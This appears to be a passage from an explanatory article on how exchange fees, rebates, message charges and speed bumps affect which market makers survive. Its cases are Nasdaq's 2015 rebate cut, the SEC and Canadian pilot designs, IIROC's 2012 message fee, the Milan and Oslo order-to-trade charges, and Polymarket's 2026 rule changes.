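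When P leaves, Q's offers move up the queue under price-time priority, so more of them trade. Q also faces less adverse selection. The last offers at a given price tend to trade only when a large order takes the whole queue, and large orders are more likely to come from someone with information, so a shorter queue gives the remaining makers more of the small, harmless trades. But Q would have to trade more than five times as many shares at a profit of 6 cents per 100 to earn what it did at 31 cents, so the firms that took the lead on Nasdaq did not necessarily earn more than before.

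P's losses don't make it obvious whether P was benign. It gave takers posted prices that didn't cover its costs, and takers paid for this through the fee. A rebate can also attract traders whose aim is to collect it. UNSW BusinessThink's *Stock exchange rebates*, an article about research from the University of New South Wales, compares high rebates to bait that attracts both useful market makers and traders who exploit the fee structure. Nasdaq's turnover figures can't be used to distinguish between these two groups.

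### Leaving the market or leaving Nasdaq

All of Nasdaq's rivals kept their own fee schedules during the experiment. Black notes that the exchange BATS charged takers 25 cents per 100 shares and paid makers 24. At a rebate of 24 cents, P earns 14 cents per 100 shares, so its best response to the cut is to send its orders to BATS. It can switch the same day and keep the same strategy and stocks.

Firm A's 99.9% cut is therefore strong evidence that it left Nasdaq's order book in these stocks, but much weaker evidence that it stopped making markets in them. Order counts also don't measure trades. A market maker that used to cancel and replace its offers thousands of times an hour could send 95% fewer orders and lose a smaller share of its trades, so Firm B's reduction could include some adaptation.

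Trading volumes suggest that makers moved to other exchanges. Black estimated that total volume in the 14 stocks rose by about 12% across all exchanges, relative to a control group of similar stocks. Nasdaq's volume did not change relative to the controls, so the increase occurred elsewhere. He suggests that makers kept posting offers, but where rebates were higher, and that takers followed. Comerford and Ito add that inverted exchanges, which pay takers and charge makers, also lost share in these stocks. This makes sense if exchanges like BATS gained the makers, while Nasdaq's new 5-cent fee attracted some of the takers who had used inverted exchanges to save money.

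These totals don't show who was trading. Some of the extra volume may have come from dark pools, and other firms may have supplied the offers on BATS. Distinguishing firms that left the market from those that moved elsewhere would require records that follow each firm across every exchange.

Estimates of Nasdaq's lost market share also differ. Nasdaq put the loss at 1.5 percentage points relative to its controls, and Black put it at 2.4 points. UNSW BusinessThink reports a fall of 10%. If that means a tenth of Nasdaq's roughly 37% share in these stocks, the loss was 3.7 points, which is closer to the other estimates. All these losses are small compared with the change in who was making markets on Nasdaq.

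### Prices, depth and the cost of an order

Nasdaq found little change in the quality of quotes, although the number of shares displayed in its own book fell by 45%. Both findings can be true because an investor's broker can use the best price on any exchange. If a maker moves an offer from Nasdaq to BATS at the same price, Nasdaq's book becomes thinner but the best price in the market stays the same.

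The Trade's *Nasdaq pricing trial increases book depth* (2015) reports the opposite result for depth, citing an ITG analysis that also found market quality had improved. Nasdaq's comparison with control stocks is the better guide, because ITG instead compared trading during the experiment with trading in January.

Black reached a less favourable conclusion than Nasdaq because he measured something else, the accuracy of prices. Nobody can observe a stock's true value, so he used a statistical model in which

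p = f + s

Here p is the logarithm of the midpoint, f is the underlying value and s is the pricing error. The model assumes that f moves unpredictably and that its changes last, while errors fade:

next s = (1 − α) × s + new disturbance

If α is 0.5, an error of 6 cents shrinks to about 3 cents in the next period and 1.5 in the one after, unless something new disturbs the price. A price jump therefore counts mostly as an error if it soon reverses and as news if it lasts. Black estimated the model using the best prices across all exchanges at one-minute intervals.

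He found that the average error rose by 0.22% of the share price relative to the control stocks, or about 5.5 cents for a typical $25 share. He attributes the increase to wider spreads and a fall in informed trading by retail investors and others who trade through brokers. If his explanation is right, rebates make prices more accurate.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. It is 22 times the change in the rebate and more than twice the average spread on these stocks, which was 2.3 cents before the experiment. The averages also seem to depend on a few extreme days or stocks. Before the cut, the average error was 2.19% in the test stocks and 0.40% in the controls, but the median was 0.03% in both. Black acknowledges that such differences raise a concern about parallel trends. If a few volatile stocks happened to become more volatile in February, the estimated effect of the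 fee change would include that increase.

Black's evidence on spreads is also narrower than his conclusion. Because other exchanges could keep the market-wide spread unchanged, he measured how often Nasdaq had the best price. The share of time that Nasdaq had the best buying price fell by about 13 percentage points relative to the controls, and the drop for selling prices was nearly the same. This shows that makers on Nasdaq became less competitive, but not that investors faced a wider spread once their brokers had checked the other exchanges.

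Black's figures on informed trading are more relevant to who survives. Takers' average gains in the first minute and the first 15 minutes after a trade fell, so makers lost less to them. Makers also lost less to informed takers in Toronto, where the rebate had gone up, and Black notes the contradiction. One possible reason is that the Toronto Stock Exchange was the main market for its stocks, and much of the effect there came from retail investors who began accepting offers. Nasdaq's traders had a dozen other exchanges to choose from, so the cut may have changed who traded with whom on each exchange. Black's data don't identify traders, so he can't show that retail investors caused the change.

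The third analysis did use records of individual traders. Lin, Swan and Harris studied the experiment in *Does Maker-Taker Limit Order Subsidy Improve Market Outcomes?*, and UNSW BusinessThink describes their results. The chance that an offer posted on Nasdaq would trade rose from 3.65% to 14.86%. If the number of offers that traded stayed the same, makers must have posted about 75% fewer of them:

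1 − 3.65 / 14.86 = 0.754

Most of the missing offers would then be ones that makers used to cancel before anyone accepted them. But offers that rarely trade can still be useful to someone buying many shares at once. The researchers found that costs including fees fell for small orders but rose for large ones, because large orders quickly used up the offers in the thinner book.

A simple order book shows how both can be true. Suppose makers offer 1,000 shares at each price from $10.02 upwards before the cut and 550 after it, or 45% fewer.

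| Order | Total cost before, including fee | Total cost after, including fee | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 500 shares | $5,011.50 | $5,010.25 | −$1.25 |
| Buy 1,500 shares | $15,039.50 | $15,044.25 | +$4.75 |

The small buyer pays $10.02 a share in both cases and saves on the fee. The large buyer used to need two price levels to fill the order and now needs three, which adds more cost than the fee saving removes. If the missing offers have moved to BATS, the large buyer can avoid some of this cost by splitting the order between the two exchanges, so measuring the harm from Nasdaq's book alone overstates it.

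Lin, Swan and Harris conclude that rebates are worth having and recommend raising the legal limit on taker fees, so that large investors can find deep books on high-rebate exchanges while small traders use inverted ones. Nasdaq, which earns its money from the kind of pricing they defend, invited Lin to help analyse the experiment and gave the researchers its data, which made the work possible. Changing the rebate on every exchange would be a better test of their recommendation, since the loss of depth on one exchange doesn't measure the loss to the market.

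### Tests that would have covered every exchange

Nasdaq had shown that an exchange that cuts its rebate when its rivals don't loses makers to them. Its chief executive, Robert Greifeld, concluded that the fee limit should fall for all exchanges. He said lower fees and rebates could be good for the market, according to Markets Media's *Nasdaq CEO Backs Lowering Maker-Taker Fees, SEC Pilot Program*. By then, an SEC advisory subcommittee had suggested testing fee limits of 20, 10 and 2 cents per 100 shares.

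In December 2018 the SEC adopted a more ambitious test, the Transaction Fee Pilot, to study how fees and rebates affect where brokers send orders and how well those orders trade. Markets Media's *SEC Green Lights Transaction Fee Pilot* sets out the groups:

| Group | Stocks | Limit on taker fee, per 100 shares | Rebates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test group 1 | 730 | 10 cents | Allowed |
| Test group 2 | 730, plus stocks also listed in Canada | 30 cents | Banned, with an exception for some market makers |
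| Control group | All other eligible stocks | 30 cents | Allowed |

This design would have fixed the main weaknesses of Nasdaq's experiment. It covered 1,460 randomly selected stocks instead of 14 that one exchange had picked, and a maker in a test stock could not have recovered its rebate by moving to BATS. In the first group, an exchange that charged 10 cents and kept 2 cents could have paid a rebate of 8 cents, leaving P with a loss of 2 cents per 100 shares. P would have had to change its strategy, move to other stocks or stop. Makers could still have moved their money into the control stocks, so the pilot would not have eliminated relocation entirely.

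The SEC's pilot never produced a result. Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and Cboe, another large exchange company, sued in February 2019. In June 2020 the D.C. Circuit (2020), the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled in their favour. It objected that the pilot's purpose was "to gather data" for a possible later decision, not to try out a new regulation. Thomson Reuters' *Appeals Court Tosses SEC's Maker-Taker Pilot* (2020) quotes the court's central point, that the SEC had no authority to issue a "one-off" rule merely to find out whether a problem existed.

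Under the ruling, the SEC can't impose an experiment only to learn whether rebates cause harm, even though it may need one to find out. But the judges disagreed about how far this limit went. According to a concurring opinion described in Sherry (2020), the agency can run experimental pilots without specific permission from Congress if it first takes a position on what is wrong and how the rule would help. A better-justified pilot might therefore have survived.

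Canada's securities regulators had planned a related test. *Design Report for the CSA Pilot Study on Rebate Prohibition* (Malinova, Park and Shkilko, 2019) proposed banning rebates for selected securities on all Canadian marketplaces. The ban would also have covered discounts on taker fees that depended on how much a firm traded as a maker, since marketplaces could have used these in place of rebates.

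The researchers would have matched similar stocks and then chosen one of each pair at random for the ban. To find good pairs, they planned to add up the squared proportional differences between two stocks i and j:

error = Σ [(Cᵢ − Cⱼ) / (Cᵢ + Cⱼ)]²

where C is each characteristic in turn, namely company size, share price and trading volume. If two stocks have equal size and volume but prices of $20 and $30, the error is (10/50)², or 0.04. Dividing by the sum prevents a characteristic measured in billions of dollars from swamping one measured in tens.

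Commenters on the first version of the design, from July 2018, had worried about exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of securities that trade like a single stock. If two funds tracked the same index and the ban applied to only one, investors might have moved to whichever was cheaper to trade. The revised design therefore put both funds in the same group and matched them with funds that tracked something else. This would have reduced the chance that the experiment itself favored some funds over others.

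The Canadian plan also came closest to a study of which agents survive. It was to use detailed order records to report results separately for market makers, high-frequency traders, retail investors and institutions, and to count how many participants supplied offers. Identifiers that worked across marketplaces could have shown whether a maker that disappeared from one was still active on another. The plan depended partly on the SEC's, because many large Canadian companies also trade in the United States. A ban in Canada alone might have sent makers across the border, and the 2020 ruling removed the American half.

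### The limit on fees in late 2026

The SEC has since tried an ordinary rule. In 2024 it decided to lower the limit on taker fees to 10 cents per 100 shares, which would leave exchanges less money for rebates. Cboe and others challenged the decision, and the SEC suspended the new limit while the case was pending. The appeals court rejected the challenge in October 2025. The SEC then delayed compliance until November 2026, and in June 2026 it added another year, saying that exchanges and brokers already had too many other system changes to make.

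Nasdaq, the New York Stock Exchange and Cboe all supported a delay. MEMX, a newer exchange, asked for narrower relief. It wanted to keep the old limit for stocks that still trade in one-cent steps and set a 15-cent limit for those that move to half-cent steps. The SEC took no position on that request.

The lower limit may change again before it takes effect. In June 2026 the SEC also proposed abolishing the trade-through rule, which stops an exchange from trading at a worse price than another exchange displays (Law360, *SEC Proposes Rescinding Trade-Through Rule*). Jamie Selway, the SEC's head of trading, expects a decision in the first quarter of 2027, according to the investment newsletter *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026). Selway said recommendations on fee limits and price steps would come at the same time as any change to that rule.

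If the 10-cent limit takes effect, no exchange will be able to fund a 29-cent rebate from its taker fees, so makers like P will have no exchange like BATS to move to. But the limit will apply to every stock priced at $1 or more, so researchers will have no similar group of untreated stocks for comparison. Some of those stocks will also switch to half-cent price steps on the same day. If their leading makers then change, it will be hard to tell whether the smaller rebate or the smaller price step was responsible.

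## Charging for messages: Canada in 2012

A fee or rebate on trades affects a market maker only when someone accepts its offer, but most of a fast market maker's orders never lead to a trade. Korajczyk and Murphy (2018), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, identified 68 high-frequency market makers in Canadian data from 2012 and 2013. These firms posted about 33 orders for each trade they made and cancelled nearly all the others. On 1 April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging for every order, change and cancellation.

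### Why makers cancel, and why a regulator might charge for it

Suppose a maker offers to buy a bank's shares at $20.00 and to sell them at $20.02, and news then raises their value from $20.01 to $20.03. The offer to sell is now too cheap, so the maker cancels both offers and posts new ones at $20.02 and $20.04, which takes four messages. If this happens 50 times before anyone trades, the maker sends 200 messages for one trade. A maker that updates less often leaves outdated offers for better-informed traders to take. Getco, a large electronic market maker, warned the regulator that a message fee would add to this risk.

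The regulator was the Investment Industry Regulatory Organization of Canada (IIROC), which monitored trading on all Canadian stock exchanges and recovered its costs from the industry. Its computers had to process every message, whether or not a trade followed. Until 2012 it charged firms by the number of shares they traded, so a firm could send a million orders, cancel them all and pay nothing. Investment Executive reports that IIROC called the old fees unfair because they did not account for messages or order-to-trade ratios. IIROC presented the new fee as a way to share costs and said it had tried to be neutral between makers and takers.

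### How IIROC calculated a bill

IIROC divided its monthly costs into two parts. In simplified form, a firm's bill was

bill = I × (m / M) + C × (n / N)

where I is the technology cost of monitoring the market, m the firm's messages and M everyone's messages. C is all other monitoring costs, n the firm's trades and N everyone's trades. IIROC sent its bills to exchanges and brokers, and brokers apparently passed them on to high-frequency clients but charged small investors only through commissions.

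The main study of the fee is *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013). They cite a report by the bank CIBC that put the April rates at about $0.00022 a message and $0.055 a trade, and they estimate that the old fee on a 200-share trade was about $0.022. The average message-intensive trader in their data sent 250,000 messages a day and took part in about 5,000 trades. If all its trades were for 200 shares, its daily bill would have changed as follows.

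| Part of the bill | Before April 2012 | April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | $0 | $55 |
| Trades | $110 | $275 |
| Total | $110 | $330 |

The bill triples, but most of the increase comes from the charge on trades. A trader that sent 30% fewer messages would have saved only $16.50 a day.

Malinova and colleagues think traders reacted to a fee they could not predict. IIROC set the rates after the month had ended, and it did not publish the total number of messages. A firm's rate also depended on what its rivals did. If IIROC had to recover $850,000 from 3.3 billion messages, each would cost about $0.00026. If other firms stopped quoting and the total fell to 1.1 billion, each message would cost three times as much. The first bills arrived in May and caused some "sticker shock", according to *Canadian Regulation Fees Spark Debate* (Flanagan, 2012).

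IIROC expected about 85% of firms to pay less under the new system and 15% to pay more. CIBC estimated that electronic traders' share of the total rose from around 80% to over 95%.

### Sorting traders by their behaviour

Malinova and colleagues used Toronto Stock Exchange records for 248 companies in March and April 2012. Each message had an identifier for its source, and the researchers sorted these identifiers using mainly data from before the fee.

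The study classed 94 of the 3,516 identifiers as message-intensive because they were in the top 5% both for total messages and for messages per trade, and left no orders in the book overnight. These 94 sent 82% of all messages. They were mostly makers, since 74% of the value they traded came from offers they had posted, though some may have been programs carrying out trades for institutions.

To identify retail traders, the researchers used a list of 125 identifiers from a dark pool that accepts taker orders only from small investors. This is more reliable than guessing from order sizes, as Malinova and Park had to do for Toronto in 2005. The researchers classed another 109 identifiers as institutions because each had built up a net position of more than $25 million in at least one stock.

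### Fewer messages and wider spreads

The total number of trades, quotes and cancellations fell by about 30% from March to April, and the average quoted spread rose by 9%. The table shows the estimated market-wide changes. The spreads are half-spreads, measured from the midpoint to one side, and makers' revenue excludes rebates.

| Measure | Change, in basis points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
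| Quoted half-spread | +0.49 | 0.14 |
| Effective half-spread | +0.35 | 0.13 |
| Price impact after five minutes | +0.82 | 0.19 |
| Makers' revenue | −0.44 | 0.13 |

Makers charged more per trade and still earned less, because prices moved further against them after they traded. This fits Getco's warning about outdated offers. The fee was too small to explain the wider spread. At the average share price of about $24, an extra 0.49 basis points on 200 shares is worth 24 cents, but the bill in the earlier example rises by only 4.4 cents a trade. Makers therefore seem to have widened their spreads to cover extra risk, or a fee they expected to be larger.

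To connect the spread to the messages, the researchers used the start of the fee as an instrument. An instrument is an outside event that changes the suspected cause and, by assumption, affects the outcome in no other way. The fee lowered the logarithm of message-intensive traders' messages by 0.29 while the quoted half-spread rose by 0.49 basis points. Dividing one by the other gives

0.49 / 0.29 ≈ 1.7

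so a 10% fall in these traders' messages widens the half-spread by about 0.17 basis points.

This calculation can't show that the fee caused the change. The fee covered every Canadian stock, so the study had no control group and compared April with March, adjusting for expected volatility in the US market. The value of trading in the average stock also fell by 24% in April. Some of the drop in messages would probably have happened without the fee, although messages per trade also fell, from about 34 to 28. The researchers note that US message traffic did not drop noticeably at the time. They also cite a study by Lepone and Sacco that found wider spreads on Chi-X's Canadian exchange over 19 months.

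The message-intensive traders mostly adapted. They sent far fewer messages, but their share of the value traded in an average stock did not fall. It was 18.3% in March and 18.8% in April. Unlike makers on Nasdaq in 2015, they could not avoid the charge by moving to another exchange in the country, because IIROC charged for messages on all Canadian exchanges. The study did not follow individual firms, so a few may have left while others grew.

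### Who paid for the wider spread

Malinova and colleagues found different effects on small investors and institutions.

| Change, in basis points | Retail traders | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Effective half-spread paid as takers | +0.15 (not significant) | +0.49 |
| Price impact suffered as makers | +0.94 | +1.14 |
| Same-day return on all trades | −3.93 | +1.36 (not significant) |
| Same-day return as takers | −1.85 (not significant) | +5.20 |

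The same-day return compares the prices at which a group traded with the closing price. Retail traders acted as makers for 46% of the value they traded, so they were exposed to adverse selection even though their costs as takers barely changed. The researchers had expected slow traders' offers to be no riskier than before. One possible reason the risk rose is that fast makers posted fewer offers, so retail offers were more often first in line when an informed taker arrived.

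The latest version of the study changes the finding for retail takers. *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, still listed under 2012, reports that market-wide spreads rose by 13%, that retail investors paid 9% more in effective spreads, and that 30% fewer of their taker orders led to trades. For institutions that traded only as takers, the total cost of an order rose by almost 29%. Both versions report the same 30% fall in messages. The revised figures are the better evidence, so the fee appears to have hurt small investors as takers too.

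Korajczyk and Murphy found that the largest trades became cheaper. They used IIROC's own records, which cover every Canadian marketplace, and examined about 1.2 million purchases and sales worth at least $100,000. They measured each one's cost by how far its average price was from the midpoint when it began. After the fee, this cost changed by

change in basis points = 3.0 − 0.98 × ln(size / $100,000)

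| Size of the whole trade | Change in cost, in basis points |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | +3.0 |
| $720,000 (the average) | +1.1 |
| $2.1 million | 0 |
| $6.8 million (the top 1%) | −1.1 |

The 7% of these trades that were larger than $2.1 million accounted for about 45% of the total value. The part of the cost that grows with trade size fell most, by about 28%, for institutions whose earlier trades had been the most profitable.

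When a large buyer splits its order into many small trades, fast makers can recognise the pattern. They raise their prices and buy back shares they have just sold, which puts them in competition with the buyer. Korajczyk and Murphy found that fast makers unwound 32.4% of an ordinary position within 15 minutes while an institution was trading, compared with 21.6% at other times. The fee made it more expensive to keep revising offers in this way.

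These results are compatible with the rise in price impact that Malinova and colleagues found. Their study followed the price for five minutes after each trade, while Korajczyk and Murphy measured how quickly costs increased with the size of a whole order. The fee could make each outdated offer more costly to its maker and still help a fund that was buying for hours. The same cancellations can therefore narrow the spread for a small investor while raising the price for a large one.

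### Two firms with the same number of messages

Some traders send orders to cause harm. In quote stuffing, a firm posts and cancels huge numbers of orders to slow its rivals' computers. In spoofing, a firm posts orders it does not want filled, to mislead others about supply or demand, and then cancels them. A fee on messages applies to both practices and to ordinary quote updates.

Suppose two firms each post 300,000 orders in a day, complete 1,000 trades and cancel the other 299,000 orders. Each has sent 600,000 messages. The first firm, the updater, keeps its offers in line with the news. The second, the flooder, slows down other traders and takes their outdated offers. At the April 2012 rates, both pay

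600,000 × $0.00022 + 1,000 × $0.055 = $187

A higher fee does not solve the problem. If IIROC charged ten times as much per message, each firm would owe $1,375. If the updater earned $500 a day before the fee and the flooder earned $2,000, the updater would leave and the flooder would stay. If their profits were reversed, the flooder would leave. The fee removes whichever firm earns less per message, and those earnings do not depend on whether the firm helps or harms other traders.

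Selection against messages can therefore also select against narrow spreads. A narrow spread is a correlated trait, meaning one that changes because it is linked to another trait under selection. A later section describes a similar effect among language models. Blockchain operators face the same difficulty with bots that send failed transactions in bulk.

A charge on the ratio of orders to trades may better target a flooder that trades very little, but it could also penalize useful makers. If the flooder made only ten trades, its Canadian bill would fall to about $133 while its ratio rose to 30,000 orders per trade. Makers in exchange-traded funds can also have high ratios, because a fund's value changes whenever the stocks it holds do, so they have to update their quotes constantly. Khomyn and Putnins (2017) argue that taxing these makers would reduce liquidity. A flooder can also lower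 its ratio by making many tiny trades.

### Order-to-trade charges in Milan and Oslo

Exchanges in Milan and Oslo introduced ratio charges in the same year. The Milan exchange reportedly did so at the Italian regulator's request. Friederich and Payne (2015) studied the Milan charge in *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity*, and Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018) studied the Oslo charge in *Throttling hyperactive robots*.

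| Feature | Canada | Milan | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 April 2012 | 2 April 2012 | 1 September 2012 |
| Charge begins | With the first message | Above 100 orders per trade | Above 70 orders per trade |
| Period | Month | Day | Month |
| Rate | About $0.00022 per message | €0.01 to €0.025 per extra order, up to €1,000 a day | 0.05 kroner per extra order |
| Main exemptions | Some for registered market makers | None | Orders left unchanged for over a second, and changes that improve an offer |

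In Milan, the updater and the flooder would again pay the same. Each sends 300 orders per trade, which puts it 200,000 orders over the limit. The fee would be €2,000, but it is capped at €1,000.

Oslo's exemptions can separate the updater from the flooder. When a stock's value rises, the updater raises both its offers. The higher offer to buy is an improvement, so it does not count. Many of its other offers will last longer than a second, so they do not count either. If only 30,000 of the updater's orders count, its ratio is 30 and it pays nothing. The flooder cancels everything within milliseconds, so all 300,000 of its orders count. If it does this every trading day, it owes 230,000 × 0.05 = 11,500 kroner a day. Oslo also ignored trades worth less than 500 kroner, which made it harder to lower the ratio with tiny trades. A spoofer could still avoid the charge by leaving each misleading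 offer in place for slightly more than a second.

### Why the measured effects differ

Friederich and Payne compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar stocks from other European countries. Spreads in Milan did not change relative to the controls, although Jørgensen and colleagues cite the study as finding a 15% increase. The number of shares on offer fell by about 20% at the best prices and by 30% across the best five price levels. Price impact rose by around 45%.

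The design of the charge may explain why Milan lost depth while Canada had wider spreads. An offer several cents away from the best price seldom trades, so it raises a firm's ratio of orders to trades, and Milan's charge gave firms a reason to stop posting such offers. Canada charged for every update, whatever the offer's price, which gave market makers a reason to update less often and protect themselves with a wider spread.

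The charge in Milan applied to very few firms, since only about three of the exchange's 90 or so members had regularly exceeded 100 orders per trade. After the charge began, the average ratio of orders to trades fell to ten or less, far below the level at which anyone had to pay. Friederich and Payne suspect that the firms wanted to avoid provoking the regulator into stricter measures. Makers do not seem to have moved their offers elsewhere, because depth also fell across Milan and its rivals combined. But *Curbing the growth of stock trading?* examined the same charge over a longer period and found no meaningful impact.

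In Oslo, Jørgensen and colleagues compared stocks with high and low order-to-trade ratios in May and September 2012. They found no significant change in spreads, depth or volatility, and no sign that trading had moved to other exchanges. They attributed this to the exemptions, which let makers keep updating their offers. The exchange told them that no trader had ever had to pay.

But the Oslo charge may have had little effect of any kind. The researchers' main evidence that traders adapted is the change in each trader's ratio in each stock between May and September. Ratios that started above 50 fell by 36% on average, while lower ones rose by 54%. Regression to the mean, which also affected the rankings of Nasdaq's makers, would produce the same pattern without any charge. The estimates for spreads are also imprecise. In one comparison the margin of error was about 0.4 percentage points,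 in a market where the average spread was 2.8%, so the researchers could have missed an increase as large as Canada's.

The American exchange Direct Edge abandoned a similar scheme after three months in 2012. It had penalised firms that sent more than 100 messages per trade, and it concluded that the penalty may have discouraged market makers from posting offers at several prices in less active stocks. Khomyn and Putnins knew of no study in which a message charge had improved liquidity. The studies of Canada, Milan and Oslo did not measure quote stuffing or spoofing directly, so they can't show whether harmful traders left.

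An operator can also register useful firms as market makers and give them a discount, instead of trying to recognise them from their messages. Canada's exemptions worked this way, but they did not cover the informal high-frequency makers that supplied many of the offers. IIROC's successor, CIRO, still lists a message fee in its guidelines. In April 2024 it published a plan that included changes to the discount for qualified market makers, according to CIRO's *Integrated Fee Model* (2025). Mondaq's *CIRO's Proposed Integrated Fee Model* reports that CIRO proposed abolishing the discount.

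## Fees, rebates and delays on Polymarket in 2026

Canada charged fast traders for updating their offers. In 2026, Polymarket, a large prediction market, tried charging takers, paying makers, delaying takers' orders and changing how some contracts settle. Its traders use pseudonyms, but a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can read, records every completed trade and the account on each side.

### Outdated offers in 15-minute markets

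A Polymarket contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 60 cents therefore implies a chance of about 60%, and the opposite contract should cost about 40 cents. Traders buy and sell contracts through an order book until the result is known.

In September 2025 Polymarket opened markets on whether Bitcoin or another cryptocurrency would rise over the next 15 minutes. The value of each contract depends on prices that change constantly on much larger exchanges. If a maker offers the "Up" contract at 50 cents and Bitcoin then rises enough to make it worth 53, a faster trader can buy it for 50 cents before the maker cancels the offer, and sell it for 53.

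Trading in these markets was free, so even tiny gains were worth collecting. *Polymarket Introduces Dynamic Fees to Curb Latency Arbitrage in Short-Term Crypto Markets* (Chepkova, 2026) describes bots that bought when the odds were close to even and sold moments later, once Polymarket's prices had caught up. At least one account made thousands of these trades in a month and almost always won. Bots like this harm market makers, who lose what the bots gain.

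### The sequence of rule changes

Polymarket's *Predictions Changelog* (2026) confirms most of the year's changes.

| Date in 2026 | Change | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Taker fees and maker rebates in 15-minute crypto markets | Yes |
| 12 February | Five-minute crypto markets open, with fees and rebates | Yes |
| February | Removal of a 500-millisecond delay on takers | No |
| 18 February | Fees for US college basketball and Italy's Serie A | Yes |
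| 6 March | Fees for all new crypto markets | Yes |
| 30 March | Fees for politics, finance, culture and most other categories | Yes |
| 5 June | Takers can no longer cancel during a 250-millisecond delay | No |
| 10 July | Higher taker fee and lower rebate percentage in sports | Yes |
| 7 and 14 August | Short crypto contracts settle on an average price | Yes |
| 17 August | Taker delay in crypto cut from 250 to 50 milliseconds | Yes |
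| 4 September | Taker delay in crypto raised to 150 milliseconds | Yes |
| 20 November | Maker rebates depend on trading volume | Yes |

Markets on geopolitics stayed free throughout. The evidence that the delay was removed in February is weak. A report republished by MEXC, a crypto exchange, quotes a trader who noticed that the delay had gone without any announcement. The changelog does not date the delay's return either, but its August entry confirms that a 250-millisecond delay was in force by then.

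### Which price errors still pay

Polymarket's fee depends on the price of the contract:

fee = shares × rate × p(1 − p)

where p is the price in dollars. The term p(1 − p) is largest at 50 cents, when the result is most uncertain, and shrinks towards zero as the price approaches $0 or $1. At a rate of 0.04, a taker who buys 100 shares at 50 cents pays

100 × 0.04 × 0.50 × 0.50 = $1.00

and one who buys 100 shares at 95 cents pays

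100 × 0.04 × 0.95 × 0.05 = $0.19

A bot that buys an outdated offer and holds the contract until it settles pays this fee once. The bot makes money on average only if the contract is worth more than the price plus the fee.

| Price of the offer | Fee on 100 shares | Smallest error worth exploiting | Fee as a share of the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $0.19 | 0.19 cents | 3.8% |
| 50 cents | $1.00 | 1.00 cent | 2.0% |
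| 80 cents | $0.64 | 0.64 cents | 0.8% |
| 95 cents | $0.19 | 0.19 cents | 0.2% |

If an offer is half a cent too cheap, a bot that buys 100 shares loses 50 cents after the fee when the price is 50 cents, but gains 31 cents when the price is 95 cents. The fee therefore protects makers best when the odds are close to even, which is where the bots had been most active.

The bots that Chepkova describes resold their shares within moments. If they sell by accepting another trader's offer, they pay a second fee of about $1.00, so a price error of 3 cents earns them about 1 cent a share after both fees. They can avoid the second fee by posting their own offer to sell, but they have to wait for someone to accept it.

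The fee hurts bots that rely on many small pricing errors more than bots that wait for a few large ones. Shortly before a contract settles, if the result is still open, a small move in Bitcoin can change the contract's value by 20 cents or more. A one-cent fee barely reduces the gain from trading at the old price.

The rates have changed several times. According to the changelog, the January fee peaked at 1.56%, while Chepkova gives about 3.15% for a 50-cent contract. The two figures nearly agree if the first is a percentage of the $1 payout, since 1.56 cents is 3.1% of 50 cents. Polymarket reports that the rate has been 0.05 or 0.01, depending on the category, since 20 November. At 0.05, the fee on 100 shares at 50 cents is $1.25.

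Polymarket returns between 10% and 60% of the fee to frequent takers, depending on which of five reward tiers they are in, with an adjustment for price. Ignoring that adjustment, a taker in the top tier pays 50 cents where a casual trader pays $1.25. If bots fill the upper tiers, they can profit from pricing errors of just over half a cent, and the full fee falls mainly on people who trade too little to qualify for a rebate.

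### What makers receive

Until November, Polymarket put a fixed percentage of each market's taker fees into a daily pool for maker rebates. Polymarket says it divided the pool in proportion to the fees each maker's trades had generated, so large and small makers earned the same percentage of those fees.

On 10 July, Polymarket raised the fee rate in sports from 0.03 to 0.05 and cut the share of fees rebated to makers from 25% to 15%. Makers receive the same rebate on a given trade as before, because 15% of 0.05 equals 25% of 0.03, whereas Nasdaq's larger change in 2015 did cut rebates. The table shows a trade of 100 shares at 50 cents. Its last two rows assume that the 0.05 rate still applies, and the last column ignores rebates to takers.

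| Period | Taker pays | Maker's percentage | Maker receives | Polymarket keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 10 July | $0.75 | 25% | $0.1875 | $0.5625 |
| From 10 July | $1.25 | 15% | $0.1875 | $1.0625 |
| From 20 November, top maker tier | $1.25 | 15% | $0.1875 | $1.0625 |
| From 20 November, lowest maker tier | $1.25 | 0% | $0 | $1.25 |

The July change raised the fee for takers by 50 cents, and Polymarket kept the whole increase. The change gave makers no direct reason to leave, although they would earn less if the higher fee drove takers away.

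The November change is more likely to affect which makers survive. Polymarket's *Maker Rebates Program* now sets each maker's percentage by volume tier, at 0%, 3%, 7%, 10% or 15%. A small maker that needs the rebate to cover its losses may have to grow or leave, while the largest makers in sports receive the same rebate as before. No study has yet measured the effect.

For a maker with outdated offers, the taker fee can matter more than the rebate. At a fee rate of 0.05, a bot has no reason to buy an offer at 50 cents that is one cent too cheap, because the fee would wipe out the profit. The maker avoids a loss of one cent a share, which is more than five times the largest rebate.

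### How a delay protects slower makers

Polymarket deals with outdated offers more directly by holding a taker's order for a fraction of a second before matching it. If Bitcoin's price has just moved, a maker can use that time to cancel its offer. Stock exchanges use similar delays, known as speed bumps, which the next section covers.

The length of the delay determines which makers it protects. Suppose three makers need 40, 120 and 200 milliseconds to cancel an offer after Bitcoin moves, and the fastest bot's order arrives almost immediately.

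| Delay | 40-millisecond maker | 120-millisecond maker | 200-millisecond maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 milliseconds | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| 150 milliseconds | Protected | Protected | Exposed |
| 50 milliseconds | Protected | Exposed | Exposed |

Cutting the delay to 50 milliseconds in August would have exposed two of these makers, and increasing it 18 days later would have protected one of them again. Polymarket's changelog gives no reason for either change.

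The delay also let a taker's bot send an order, watch the market while Polymarket held the order, and cancel if the price moved the wrong way. *Polymarket Locks Taker Orders to Curb Automated Gaming* (2026) reports that Polymarket ended this on 5 June by refusing cancellations during the delay. Polymarket's *Order Lifecycle* confirms that takers can't cancel a delayed order, though it still gives the delay as 250 milliseconds.

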